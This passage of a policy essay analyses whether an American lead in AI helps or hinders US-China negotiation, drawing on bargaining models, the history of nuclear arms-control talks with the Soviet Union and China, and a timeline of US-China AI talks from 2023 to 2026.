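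In this example, which uses invented numbers, a leader and a follower divide benefits worth 100 in each of two periods. Each gets a share that matches its power, minus 5 lost to continued rivalry if they don't agree. The leader has 70% of the power in the first period, but both sides expect the follower to catch up by the second.

| Choice | Leader's total | Follower's total |
|---|---|---|
| Settle now, 70 to 30 in both periods | 140 | 60 |
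| Wait, then settle at 50 to 50 | 115 | 75 |
| Settle now, 70 to 30 and then 50 to 50 | 120 | 80 |

Waiting gives the follower 15 more than accepting today's terms for both periods, and it gives the leader 25 less, so the leader has good reason to settle now. The leader can still get a deal, but only if it gives up on locking in its present advantage. Both sides do better under the agreement in the last row of the table than by waiting, and neither has much reason to break it later because its terms change with the balance of power.

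If both sides expect the lead to grow to 85 against 15, their positions are reversed. The leader can expect 150 from waiting and the follower only 40, so the leader would rather delay and the follower wants to settle quickly. A growing American lead would therefore make Beijing keener to negotiate and Washington less keen, which counts against the claim that a lead makes talks possible.

The two sides may also disagree about the future. If the leader expects 85 to 15 and the follower expects parity, the leader expects 150 from waiting and the follower expects 75. Those add up to 225, but there is only 200 to divide, so no deal satisfies both. This may be close to the actual situation. Anthropic expects tighter controls to widen the American lead, and officials in Beijing may well think that Chinese chips and cheap electricity will close the gap.

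A leader that fears losing its position might also act to preserve it. Suppose sabotage or some other hostile measure would let it hold power at 70 to 30, at the same cost of 5 per period, for a total of 130. A follower that expects parity can't credibly promise the leader more than 55 in the second period, because by then it could refuse and still get 45. But it can make up the difference by offering the leader 75 in the first period.

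If the follower expects to have 80% of the power in the second period, it can't credibly promise the leader more than 25 then. It would have to hand over 105 in the first period, when there is only 100 to give, so the leader prefers the hostile measure to any available deal.

### A deal that needs a gap of the right size

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) applies similar reasoning to AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. The preliminary paper models two states that make AI discoveries at random intervals. At some unknown point, a discovery produces "transformative AI", which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting benefit.

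Under the proposed deal, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the follower keeps getting useful technology without paying to develop it. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes permanently.

In the paper's worked example, the deal fails when the follower is one discovery behind, because the follower would rather try to overtake the leader. The deal works when the gap is two discoveries. When the gap is three or more, the leader breaks the deal because the follower is no longer enough of a threat to justify keeping it. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

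The effect of a lead depends on how much ordinary AI advances are worth. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind gives up or accepts a deal, so a big lead helps prevent a race. If they are worth enough to keep the follower investing however far behind it falls, the leader may have no reason to share once its lead is big. Chinese developers keep investing heavily while trailing by months, and they earn money from models that are not the best. This seems closer to the second case, although no one has measured the values needed to apply the theoretical model.

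The follower's leverage is its ability to start racing again. Cash payments can destroy that ability. If the leader pays the follower to stop, the gap grows until the follower is no longer a threat, and the payments end. A follower that foresees this may refuse the money at the start. This is the same shifting-power problem, except that the deal itself causes the shift. Sharing technology instead preserves the follower's ability to race.

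Washington might therefore not want such a bargain if it had the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic recommends. The bargain also requires the leader to share technology, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of closing every channel, and the follower to give up transformative AI. If Salib is right to assume that Beijing would reject permanent second place, the bargain is impossible whatever the size of the gap.

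Stafford and Trager found that a deal can sometimes survive even if the leader can't tell whether the follower is doing secret research. It can survive, for example, when transformative AI is a long way off, or when failed experiments are likely or costly enough to deter the follower. People who expect transformative AI within a few years can't rely much on the first condition.

### Why verification can prevent a deal

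Most agreements would need some way to catch cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is what else inspectors learn. In their model, one state might secretly build weapons, and the other wants to check that it doesn't. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to defeat.

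A deal without inspections relies on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the paper's condition for such a deal is

(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total gain from having a deal. G is how much better off the cheat is with the new weapons than under the punishment for being caught, and k is the cost of arming. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

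With invented values of λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 30 and k = 1, cheating brings an expected gain of 5 and an expected loss of 2 + 8τ, where τ is the share of attempts that spies and satellites catch. The deal holds only if τ is at least 0.375. If τ is lower, the rivals need inspections or a more valuable deal.

Inspections raise τ, but they also help the inspecting side in any later conflict. In some cases, no level of access is both informative enough for one state and safe enough for the other. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the naval and military rivalries between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure Germany remained weak. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage.

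Iraq after the Gulf War is a more extreme case. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had nothing to hide, because it thought the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

AI inspections could reveal sensitive information about both sides. Someone checking whether an American data centre is training a banned model might learn the methods that keep the United States ahead. An inspector in China might find out which foreign chips Chinese developers depend on, and Washington could use that to tighten its export controls. A longer lead in methods gives the leader more to protect, so it may become less willing to open its facilities to inspectors even as it grows more confident in negotiations.

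*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda rather than a formal model, describes a related difficulty with using threats of sabotage to restrain AI development. If countries held each other back this way, security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see and disrupt each other's progress. A country that is behind could then restrain the leader if it had good spies and hackers. Barnett and Scher call thinking about this scenario "nascent" and doubt that it would be stable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an internationally agreed halt to frontier AI.

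Neither a large power gap nor parity prevents rivals from reaching arms control agreements. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, including some between evenly matched rivals and others that a victor imposed on a weaker enemy. The count does not show whether a gap or parity makes agreement more likely, because that would also require knowing how many rivals of each kind failed to agree.

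Vaynman argues that doubt about a rival's intentions can help the two sides reach an agreement. A government that is certain the other side will cheat doesn't bother to negotiate. Political upheaval in the rival country can reduce that certainty, which makes a deal with strict monitoring worth the risk. On this view, a change in Chinese or American politics could affect the prospects for an AI agreement more than a few months' change in the capability gap.

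### Racing safely and being willing to talk

In all three race models, more enmity either raises the danger or leaves it unchanged. The models differ on how a lead affects safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead that everyone can see never makes the leader less careful, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* a capable follower may be safer once it catches up. Ignorance can make a race less dangerous, but it makes a deal impossible if neither side has any idea what the other is doing.

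A longer lead may give the leader less reason to negotiate, even where it makes the leader more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* does not include a deal, but if we add one in which both teams promise complete safety, its formula shows why. If enmity is 0.8, the leader would still win, with a payoff of 1, and the follower would get 0.2.

| Lead | Leader's payoff from racing | Follower's payoff from racing | Follower's payoff from cheating on the deal |
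|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.025 | Almost 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.15 | Almost 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | No better than 0.2 |

With the smallest lead, the deal makes both teams eight times better off than racing does. The follower is also most tempted to cheat then, so the rivals would need good verification when they had the most to gain. With a lead of 0.8, the deal would be easy to keep, but it would give neither side anything new because the leader already races with complete safety.

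A government with a long lead might therefore be careful and still see no point in talking, while one in a close race might badly want an agreement even if it is reckless. Bessent's claim is about talking and Anthropic's claim about near parity is mainly about racing safely, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

These models also treat each country as a single decision-maker and study binding choices or self-enforcing deals. They leave out meetings between scientists who cannot commit their governments. Such meetings could still affect the result by changing what each side expects. In the two-period example, no deal was possible when the leader expected 150 from waiting and the follower expected 75, because the total of 225 exceeded the 200 to be divided. If better information lowered the leader's estimate to 120, the total would fall to 195, and both could again accept some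 division of the 200.

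## What nuclear diplomacy shows about talks between unequal rivals

American officials and scientists have discussed nuclear weapons with rivals since 1946, and talks began both when the United States had a huge lead and when the two sides were roughly equal. But the superpowers limited their own arsenals only once they were roughly equal. China, which has always been far behind them, has never accepted a limit on the size of its arsenal.

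### American and Soviet talks, from monopoly to parity

| Year | Talks | Balance of forces | Who wanted them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy | American monopoly | US government and many of its scientists | No agreement, and a Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| 1957 | First Pugwash conference | United States ahead, though both had hydrogen bombs | Scientists from ten countries | Regular meetings |
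| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | United States ahead in warheads and their design | Both governments | Tests moved underground |
| 1972 | SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Near parity | Both governments | A freeze on missile launchers and limits on missile defences |
| 1986 | Seismic monitoring project | Near parity | Soviet Academy of Sciences and an American environmental group | American instruments near the Soviet test site |

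The Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear work in every country under an international authority. The United States offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own bomb project while the American bombs still existed. The plan failed even though the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. The historian Wang (2019), in *Controlled Exchanges*, attributes the failure mainly to the two countries' conflicting interests.

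The test ban fits Bessent's claim better, at least regarding American willingness to talk. In 1958, President Eisenhower's science advisers recommended a ban because it would preserve the American lead in weapon design. The Soviet Union had been calling for one since 1955, even though it was behind.

A treaty still took five years. American, Soviet and British scientists agreed in Geneva in 1958 on how to police a test ban, but new test data then exposed loopholes in their scheme. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who led the American side in technical talks in 1959, noticed that whenever the scientists disagreed, the Soviet delegates thought verification would be easy and the Americans thought it would be hard, which was what their governments wanted to hear. He concluded that the attempt to separate the science from the politics had failed. According to Wang, historians generally credit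 the treaty to Kennedy and Khrushchev, who rethought the Cold War after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. But Panofsky believed that the treaty's ban on tests in space depended heavily on the 1959 talks.

China had not yet tested a bomb when Premier Zhou Enlai asked Zhu Guangya, the physicist who organised the bomb project, to assess the treaty. In his report, "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam", Zhu pointed out that the superpowers had already done nearly all the tests they needed and could do the rest underground, which the treaty allowed, whereas China still needed to test in the atmosphere. He was right about part of the motive. Kennedy had hoped the treaty would somehow keep China from getting the bomb, but China tested one in October 1964. Beijing objected to Amodei's slowdown in 2026 for a similar reason, that a rule applied equally to everyone favours whoever has already done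 the work.

By 1972, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither could expect to win by building more. SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States, which had more bombers and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. Their forces were far from identical, but each government could offer limits that the other wanted.

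Panofsky later said that informal meetings between American and Soviet scientists had helped persuade Moscow to accept limits on missile defences. The scientists had argued that defences drive the arms race because the other side builds more missiles to get through them. Panofsky was speaking to Chinese scientists he hoped to recruit for similar meetings, so he had a reason to play up the influence of the earlier ones.

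### What scientists could pass across

The Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists first met in July 1957, could not commit any government, but they did create lasting acquaintances. Before he became Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner attended some of the early conferences, where he met the Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan. He renewed the contact when he visited China in 1974, after the United States and China had gone more than two decades without official relations.

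American experts also used informal contacts to tell Soviet colleagues about permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, had described the idea in a public speech in 1962. The United States was ahead, but it had a selfish reason to share the idea, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have hit Americans. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the locks as a precedent for making a rival's AI safer, but warns that such help could also make it more capable.

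China also asked for help with the locks, and Washington refused. The request came in the early 1980s, when Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. He took it to Washington. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that Department of Energy officials replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. By 1994, Los Alamos staff suspected that Russia had helped China instead. If they were right, the United States gave up a chance to make Chinese weapons safer and got nothing in return.

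A seismic monitoring project in 1986 shows what American scientists could do when their own government was unwilling. The Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing the year before and wanted the United States to stop too. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify a ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, then agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismometers near the two countries' test sites. By July, American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan. The project did not produce a test ban, and the Soviet government had an obvious propaganda motive. But it showed that the Soviets would let foreign instruments in, and in 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's sites.

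### How China's weapon scientists began to talk

China was much further behind the United States than the Soviet Union was. It had carried out 45 or 46 nuclear tests when it stopped in 1996, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union. Yet Chinese weapon scientists agreed to discuss arms control with Americans in 1988, when the gap was enormous.

Panofsky, who by then chaired the US National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), went to Beijing that May. He found about 30 people waiting for him, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. In his diary he called the list of participants "somewhat frightening" because so many were so senior.

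Wang describes Panofsky's scientific standing as leverage. Chinese science was a decade or more behind after the Cultural Revolution, and Panofsky was the official adviser on a particle collider that China was building. His help earned him trust and access. In Wang's account, Panofsky did not threaten to stop helping if the Chinese refused to discuss weapons. This leverage was gentler than withholding chips, and it came from his own reputation rather than American government policy.

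The Chinese scientists had their own reasons to attend. In 1986, under international pressure, Deng Xiaoping had overruled the managers of the weapons programme and ended atmospheric testing. Zhu and his colleagues realised that diplomacy could suddenly change their work. The United States had nearly reached the limit of what it could improve in warhead design, and they expected it to push next for a ban on all tests. Because they were behind, they had reason to find out what the Americans were planning.

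The dialogue was unofficial, but Zhu had to get clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Hu Side, a weapon designer who took part in the first formal session that October, recalled that the group reported to Zhu every night and that he suggested what to ask and say. In 1991 Zhu became chairman of the Chinese Scientists' Group on Arms Control, a permanent counterpart to CISAC. The group was nominally non-governmental, but all its members worked for the state. CISAC had private funding and kept the State Department informed.

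This supervision made the Chinese scientists less candid. In the May meeting Panofsky criticised American nuclear doctrine, while none of the Chinese speakers directly questioned their government's policy. But it also meant that what they heard reached the people who made decisions. China's official position was that it would join arms-control talks only after the superpowers made deep cuts and stopped testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In October, though, members of the Chinese group privately told Panofsky's delegation that this position had softened significantly.

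China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, and Wang thinks the dialogue may have helped. In the test-ban negotiations, China wanted to keep the option of "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for purposes such as excavation. Medeiros (2001) lists this among the US-Chinese differences that seemed irreconcilable when the negotiations began in 1994. CISAC had argued against such explosions for years, citing American and Soviet failures, and China eventually gave way. But the Chinese physicist He Zuoxiu, who had resisted the argument, said he changed his mind because of the pollution the explosions would cause, not because of Panofsky. Chinese archives might show whether the dialogue helped, but historians have little access to them.

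The National Academy of Sciences' *Committee on International Security and Arms Control* describes these dialogues as a way to discuss sensitive issues even when official relations are strained. The dialogue with China initially fell short of this, lapsing after the Chinese government's crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989 and resuming only in October 1991. The gap between the American and Chinese nuclear arsenals hardly changed during that time.

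### The laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report

The American and Chinese weapons laboratories also began to work together directly. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, gives the fullest account. He pushed for this cooperation and writes as its advocate.

At first, the Chinese side was more open than the American side. In 1990 it showed five American visitors around Lop Nur, although it knew that only two were weapon scientists and that the others had links to intelligence analysis. When Chinese scientists asked to see the Nevada Test Site in 1994, the Department of Energy refused. The Chinese laboratories kept up the contact anyway, presumably because they still expected to learn more than they gave away.

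The Chinese scientists' openness had limits. In October 1994, Hecker and four colleagues visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's nuclear weapons. That same week, without telling them, CAEP tested a device at Lop Nur to demonstrate the principles of a more advanced generation of warheads. Good relations between scientists did not slow China's nuclear modernisation.

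Yang Fujia, the physicist who had arranged most of these contacts, told Hecker that he could deal with CAEP directly if he came as a scientist, but would have to go through COSTIND, the government commission for defence science and industry, if he came as an official. "No mixing", he added. Hecker found that CAEP's director could approve foreign visits and scientific collaborations himself unless foreign officials were involved.

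The American side was more tightly controlled. Hecker wanted to start with basic science and weapons safety, but the State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Six government bodies supervised it. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, writes that each side contributed its own resources and that no American money went to China. For a demonstration near Beijing in the summer of 1998, the Chinese supplied a vault, nuclear material and measuring equipment, and the Americans supplied sensors, alarms and accounting software. Both countries benefit if nobody can steal plutonium, and knowing how to guard it does not help anyone design a warhead.

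Other projects were harder to separate from secrets. In 1996 the Americans proposed recording the tremors from ordinary mining in both countries, so that analysts would not mistake them for nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run the country's test programme declined, because the data might help outsiders work out the size of past Chinese explosions. A tremor's strength depends on the local rock as well as the explosion, so knowing more about the rock could have helped foreign seismologists get better estimates from their old recordings. The worry was reasonable, since Agnew had brought pieces of rock home from Lop Nur for Los Alamos to analyse for this purpose.

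The exchanges ended in 1999 amid charges of espionage. A US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox had first investigated the transfer of missile and satellite technology, then turned to the weapons laboratories. The Cox Report's summary of its charges, *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*, accuses China of stealing classified information on seven American warheads. It lists "extensive interactions with scientists" from the laboratories as one of China's methods of collecting intelligence, along with espionage and reading unclassified publications.

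A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah confirmed that China had obtained classified design information through espionage, and judged that China had probably used it to guide its own designs rather than to copy American warheads. The connection between the espionage and the exchanges was much less clear. The panel urged the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, because they might be valuable for safety and non-proliferation. A paper in the Department of Energy's archive, *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, disputes the suggestion that the contacts were uncontrolled, saying that elaborate controls were in place from the start.

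The programme ended despite all this. American agencies and members of Congress discouraged contact, and Beijing cut off contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. The American lead was as large as ever, so it cannot explain why the cooperation ended.

Leverage explains even less of what happened next. In 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that he wanted to resume the cooperation, partly because it would improve Chinese science at a lower cost. But General Qian Shaojun, who ran nuclear weapons development, wanted a letter from Washington saying that the past exchanges had been legal and had benefited both sides. The Bush administration was prepared to call them legal but not beneficial. Hu said the Cox Report had humiliated the Chinese scientists because people at home, even friends and relatives, believed their achievements were stolen. China gave up cooperation it wanted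 because the United States would not say that both sides had benefited, and the weapons laboratories never resumed the programme.

China's weapons laboratories had also been working with Russian ones since the early 1990s, so an American refusal did not leave them isolated. Very little is public about what the Russians shared.

Two kinds of contact survived. The American laboratories worked with China's civilian nuclear agencies, for example to secure radioactive materials near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics. CAEP's scientists refused to meet the Department of Energy's laboratories but kept meeting American academics and CISAC. The National Academies later listed Chinese military institutes that work on cyber security among CISAC's partners. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme with Chinese experts on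 preventing nuclear terrorism, which ran from 2014 to 2020.

### Why China refused official talks

Santoro (2022), in *US China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, writes that the two governments had never had a dedicated official dialogue on strategic nuclear weapons, and that most discussion had taken place between experts in unofficial meetings. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on such meetings over 15 years. It stopped funding them in 2019 because fewer Chinese participants were coming and Beijing would not agree to an official dialogue, according to the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) at the Livermore weapons laboratory.

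In 2019 and 2020, the Trump administration pressed China to join the United States and Russia in three-way arms-control talks. China refused because it had only a few hundred warheads, while the other two had thousands each. Fu Cong, the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, said that China would gladly take part if the Americans came down to its level. The refusal was consistent with the Chinese view at an earlier dialogue, described by Pacific Forum (2018), that the responsibility lay with Washington and Moscow alone because they had by far the most weapons.

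American critics may see this as an excuse to keep building. *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at about 600 warheads and says it is expected to reach 1,000. Models of shifting power predict that a country in that position can expect better terms if it waits.

But the weaker side also has a military reason to avoid such talks. A small arsenal deters an attack only if some of it would survive a first strike. If the United States knew how many warheads China had and where they were, it could plan to destroy them all. China could not do the same even if it knew as much about the thousands of American warheads, so equal transparency is riskier for the weaker side.

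Washington wanted transparency when officials finally met in November 2023, but a senior American official complained afterwards that the United States had learned nothing new. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, thinks the Chinese side was disappointed too, because it saw no sign that Washington would give up its policy of "strategic competition".

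China suspended the talks in July 2024, which Reuters described as a protest against American arms sales to Taiwan. Kulacki, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the sales were only part of the reason. The Foreign Ministry spokesman also mentioned other American behaviour that had damaged trust, which Kulacki takes to include tariffs and restrictions on technology. Kulacki also cites an unofficial meeting in Shanghai four months after the official one. A Chinese expert who had taken part in such meetings for years told Kulacki's organisation that he had "lost heart". Kulacki believes that opinions like this reached the leadership and influenced its decision, which is plausible but unproven.

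Whatever its exact reasons, China, the weaker country, was using the talks as leverage. The United States wanted information about China's arsenal, and China could refuse to meet. The two presidents still agreed that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a promise that revealed nothing about either arsenal.

Unofficial contact continued here too. Hu Side, who took part in the first sessions in 1988, led the Chinese team in Shanghai 36 years later. His side brought 17 people and a group of younger experts, and insisted on a session for the younger group despite initial American objections. In July 2026, the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and two Chinese organisations held another dialogue outside Beijing, this one on nuclear security. NTI (2026) says strategic competition has derailed official engagement on the subject.

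### How far the comparison with AI goes

The nuclear record suggests that Chinese scientists will talk when China is the weaker side, provided they can learn something and their government approves. It also suggests that Beijing resists agreements that would lock in its inferior position or expose its weaknesses. Both patterns could easily recur in AI. If they do, an American lead would make it harder to get China to accept limits, but it would not necessarily stop Chinese researchers from discussing safety.

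AI differs from nuclear weapons because private companies develop and sell it. Panofsky needed to persuade one man, Zhu, who ran the relevant programme and could take the request to the military leadership. Nobody holds that position in Chinese AI, where Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with one another. In 1972 the American government did not have to worry that a missile treaty would make a company lose customers. An AI agreement would restrict firms that are trying to make money from the technology, and they would lobby over its terms.

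Software is also much harder to observe than missiles. SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could count, and seismometers can detect underground tests. Training a model gives outsiders no comparable signal of what it can do, and a developer can copy the finished model in minutes. Theft is also more damaging, because a stolen AI model works as soon as the thief has enough chips to run it, whereas a country that steals a warhead design still needs plutonium, factories and probably tests. If suspicion of espionage could end exchanges about guarding plutonium, it could end exchanges about AI even more easily.

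Nuclear diplomacy also took years. The test-ban treaty came five years after the Geneva technical talks, and a permanent Chinese group was founded three years after Panofsky's first meeting. The best Chinese AI models trail American ones by months, so the balance of capability could shift during negotiations that slow, and an agreement based on the present gap might be out of date before anyone signed it.

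China could also tolerate being behind in nuclear weapons. Its experts in Shanghai said it wanted to be able to retaliate and was not seeking parity, and a few hundred warheads may be enough for that. Beijing might accept second place in AI for decades too, if a lead turns out not to be decisive. If a lead is decisive, Chinese leaders would be much less willing to accept any agreement that left them behind, and the nuclear record would be a poor guide to their behavior.

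## Government talks on AI from 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese officials first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. They did not hold a second session until September 2026, although American models stayed ahead throughout. The two presidents addressed AI more often, usually in a sentence or two of a summit statement.

| Date and occasion | Who asked | Who took part | Result | American pressure at the time |
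|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley summit | Britain | 28 countries, with a Chinese vice minister | Joint declaration on AI risks | Chip rules tightened two weeks earlier |
| 15 November 2023, Woodside | Unclear | Biden and Xi | Promise of government talks on AI | Same rules |
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | Follow-up to Woodside | US security officials and diplomats, Chinese diplomats | Separate summaries, no agreement | Chip rules, and new tariffs that day |
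| November 2024, Lima | Unclear | Biden and Xi | Humans to control decisions on nuclear use | Chip rules |
| 13–15 May 2026, Beijing | US put AI on the agenda | Trump and Xi | Plan for a government dialogue | Chip rules, with some sales allowed |
| 20 September 2026, New York | US proposed an alert system | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng | First session of the new dialogue | Chip rules, and accusations of distillation that month |
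| 24–25 September 2026, Washington | Follow-up to New York | Trump and Xi | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Same |
| 10 November 2026, New York | Not a negotiation | Bessent and China's ambassador gave speeches | Bessent's list of topics | Same |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Unclear | Trump and Xi | Humans in military decisions, on Bessent's word alone | New limits on remote use of chips three days earlier |

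### Bletchley and Woodside

Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit, and some members of the governing Conservative Party objected. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked Rishi Sunak to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security. Sunak answered that a serious strategy for AI had to try to include all the leading AI powers. His argument would hold even if Truss was right about Beijing's aims, since a Chinese model could cause harm abroad whatever the government wanted.

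Sunak kept China's invitation but limited its role. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke on the first day and shared the stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had just tightened the chip rules. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and AI companies agreed that governments would help test new models before release. China had signed the general statement about the dangers of AI but was not part of the testing agreement.

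Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco. The White House said they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks, and Beijing listed an AI dialogue among the results. Neither side gave a date or an agenda. Xi also complained about export controls, and Biden said the United States would keep protecting its advanced technology.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

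The promised talks took place six months later, on the day the Biden administration announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors. Singer writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

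According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side of the meeting, but the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator also took part. Geopolitechs compares the Chinese approach to past climate talks with the United States, which had a technical subject but also gave the two countries something to cooperate on. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the meeting as a channel for managing particular risks.

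The two summaries reflected these different purposes. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. China also wanted the United Nations to take the main role in governing AI, which the United States did not endorse. The talks produced no joint statement and no plan for a shared project.

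Singer adds that the United States rejected a deal in 2024 to ease chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and he recommends rejecting it again. If he is right about 2024, the United States had something China wanted and decided not to trade it for safety.

Biden and Xi held their last meeting in Lima that November. The White House announced that both sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Accounts differ on what led to this statement. Singer says that Geneva "failed to deliver meaningful progress". The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits Geneva with producing the statement, while Shanahan, the retired general, credits years of unofficial meetings. All three could be partly right, because the Geneva session may have settled nothing but started work that officials finished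 elsewhere.

### The two-year freeze

*China-US launch AI dialogue* reports that the governments did not formally discuss AI risks for two years between Geneva and the Beijing summit. The Lima statement came during that period, so the gap between agreements was closer to 18 months.

Washington seems to have been the less willing side for most of this period. According to Geopolitechs, many people expected Trump to restart the dialogue when he returned to office, but his administration was lukewarm, and the two governments' AI negotiations were mostly about chips and computing power. In February 2025, China signed the Paris AI summit's statement and the United States refused to. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, China's summary of the meeting listed AI among the fields with good prospects for cooperation, but no dialogue followed.

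Early in 2026, Chinese experts publicly asked for talks. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official AI dialogue to resume. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Neither could commit the Chinese government, though they are unlikely to have contradicted official policy.

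The country that was ahead therefore saw less need to talk. The bargaining models predict this when the leader expects its lead to grow, but the Trump administration also disliked international rules on AI in general, so the US lead may have had little effect.

### Beijing, May 2026

AI was on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Four days after the summit ended, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, but did not say what it would cover. Geopolitechs noted at the time that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue, so the details came from American television interviews.

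Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models from criminals and terrorists and could begin within four to eight weeks. Chinese officials had not confirmed either point when *China-US launch AI dialogue* was published.

Trump's account fits badly with the idea that a lead in AI makes agreement easier. He told Fox News that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and that Xi had been "very surprised" by American progress, though there is only Trump's word for Xi's reaction. Asked about guardrails, he said he wanted some but that they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other".

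### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent's timeline of four to eight weeks would have meant a session by mid-July, but it took about 18 weeks. On 20 September, He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua carried by China Daily, is mostly about trade and has one sentence on AI. Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism and named He and Bessent as the leads, according to *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a report by the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. The earlier Geneva talks took place outside that mechanism.

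Moving AI from the diplomats to the trade negotiators gave the subject a much more senior Chinese representative. It also put AI safety in the same economic channel as tariffs, so a trade dispute could now interrupt talks on both. Before the summit, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, had advised keeping export controls in the economic channels and safety talks separate.

Kimmel lists other ways such talks fail. China has suspended dialogues over unrelated crises, including the American bombing of its embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision between a US spy plane and a Chinese jet. Agreements can also be impossible to enforce. In 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal business secrets for its companies. The agreement did not last, and neither side trusted the other to judge its intent.

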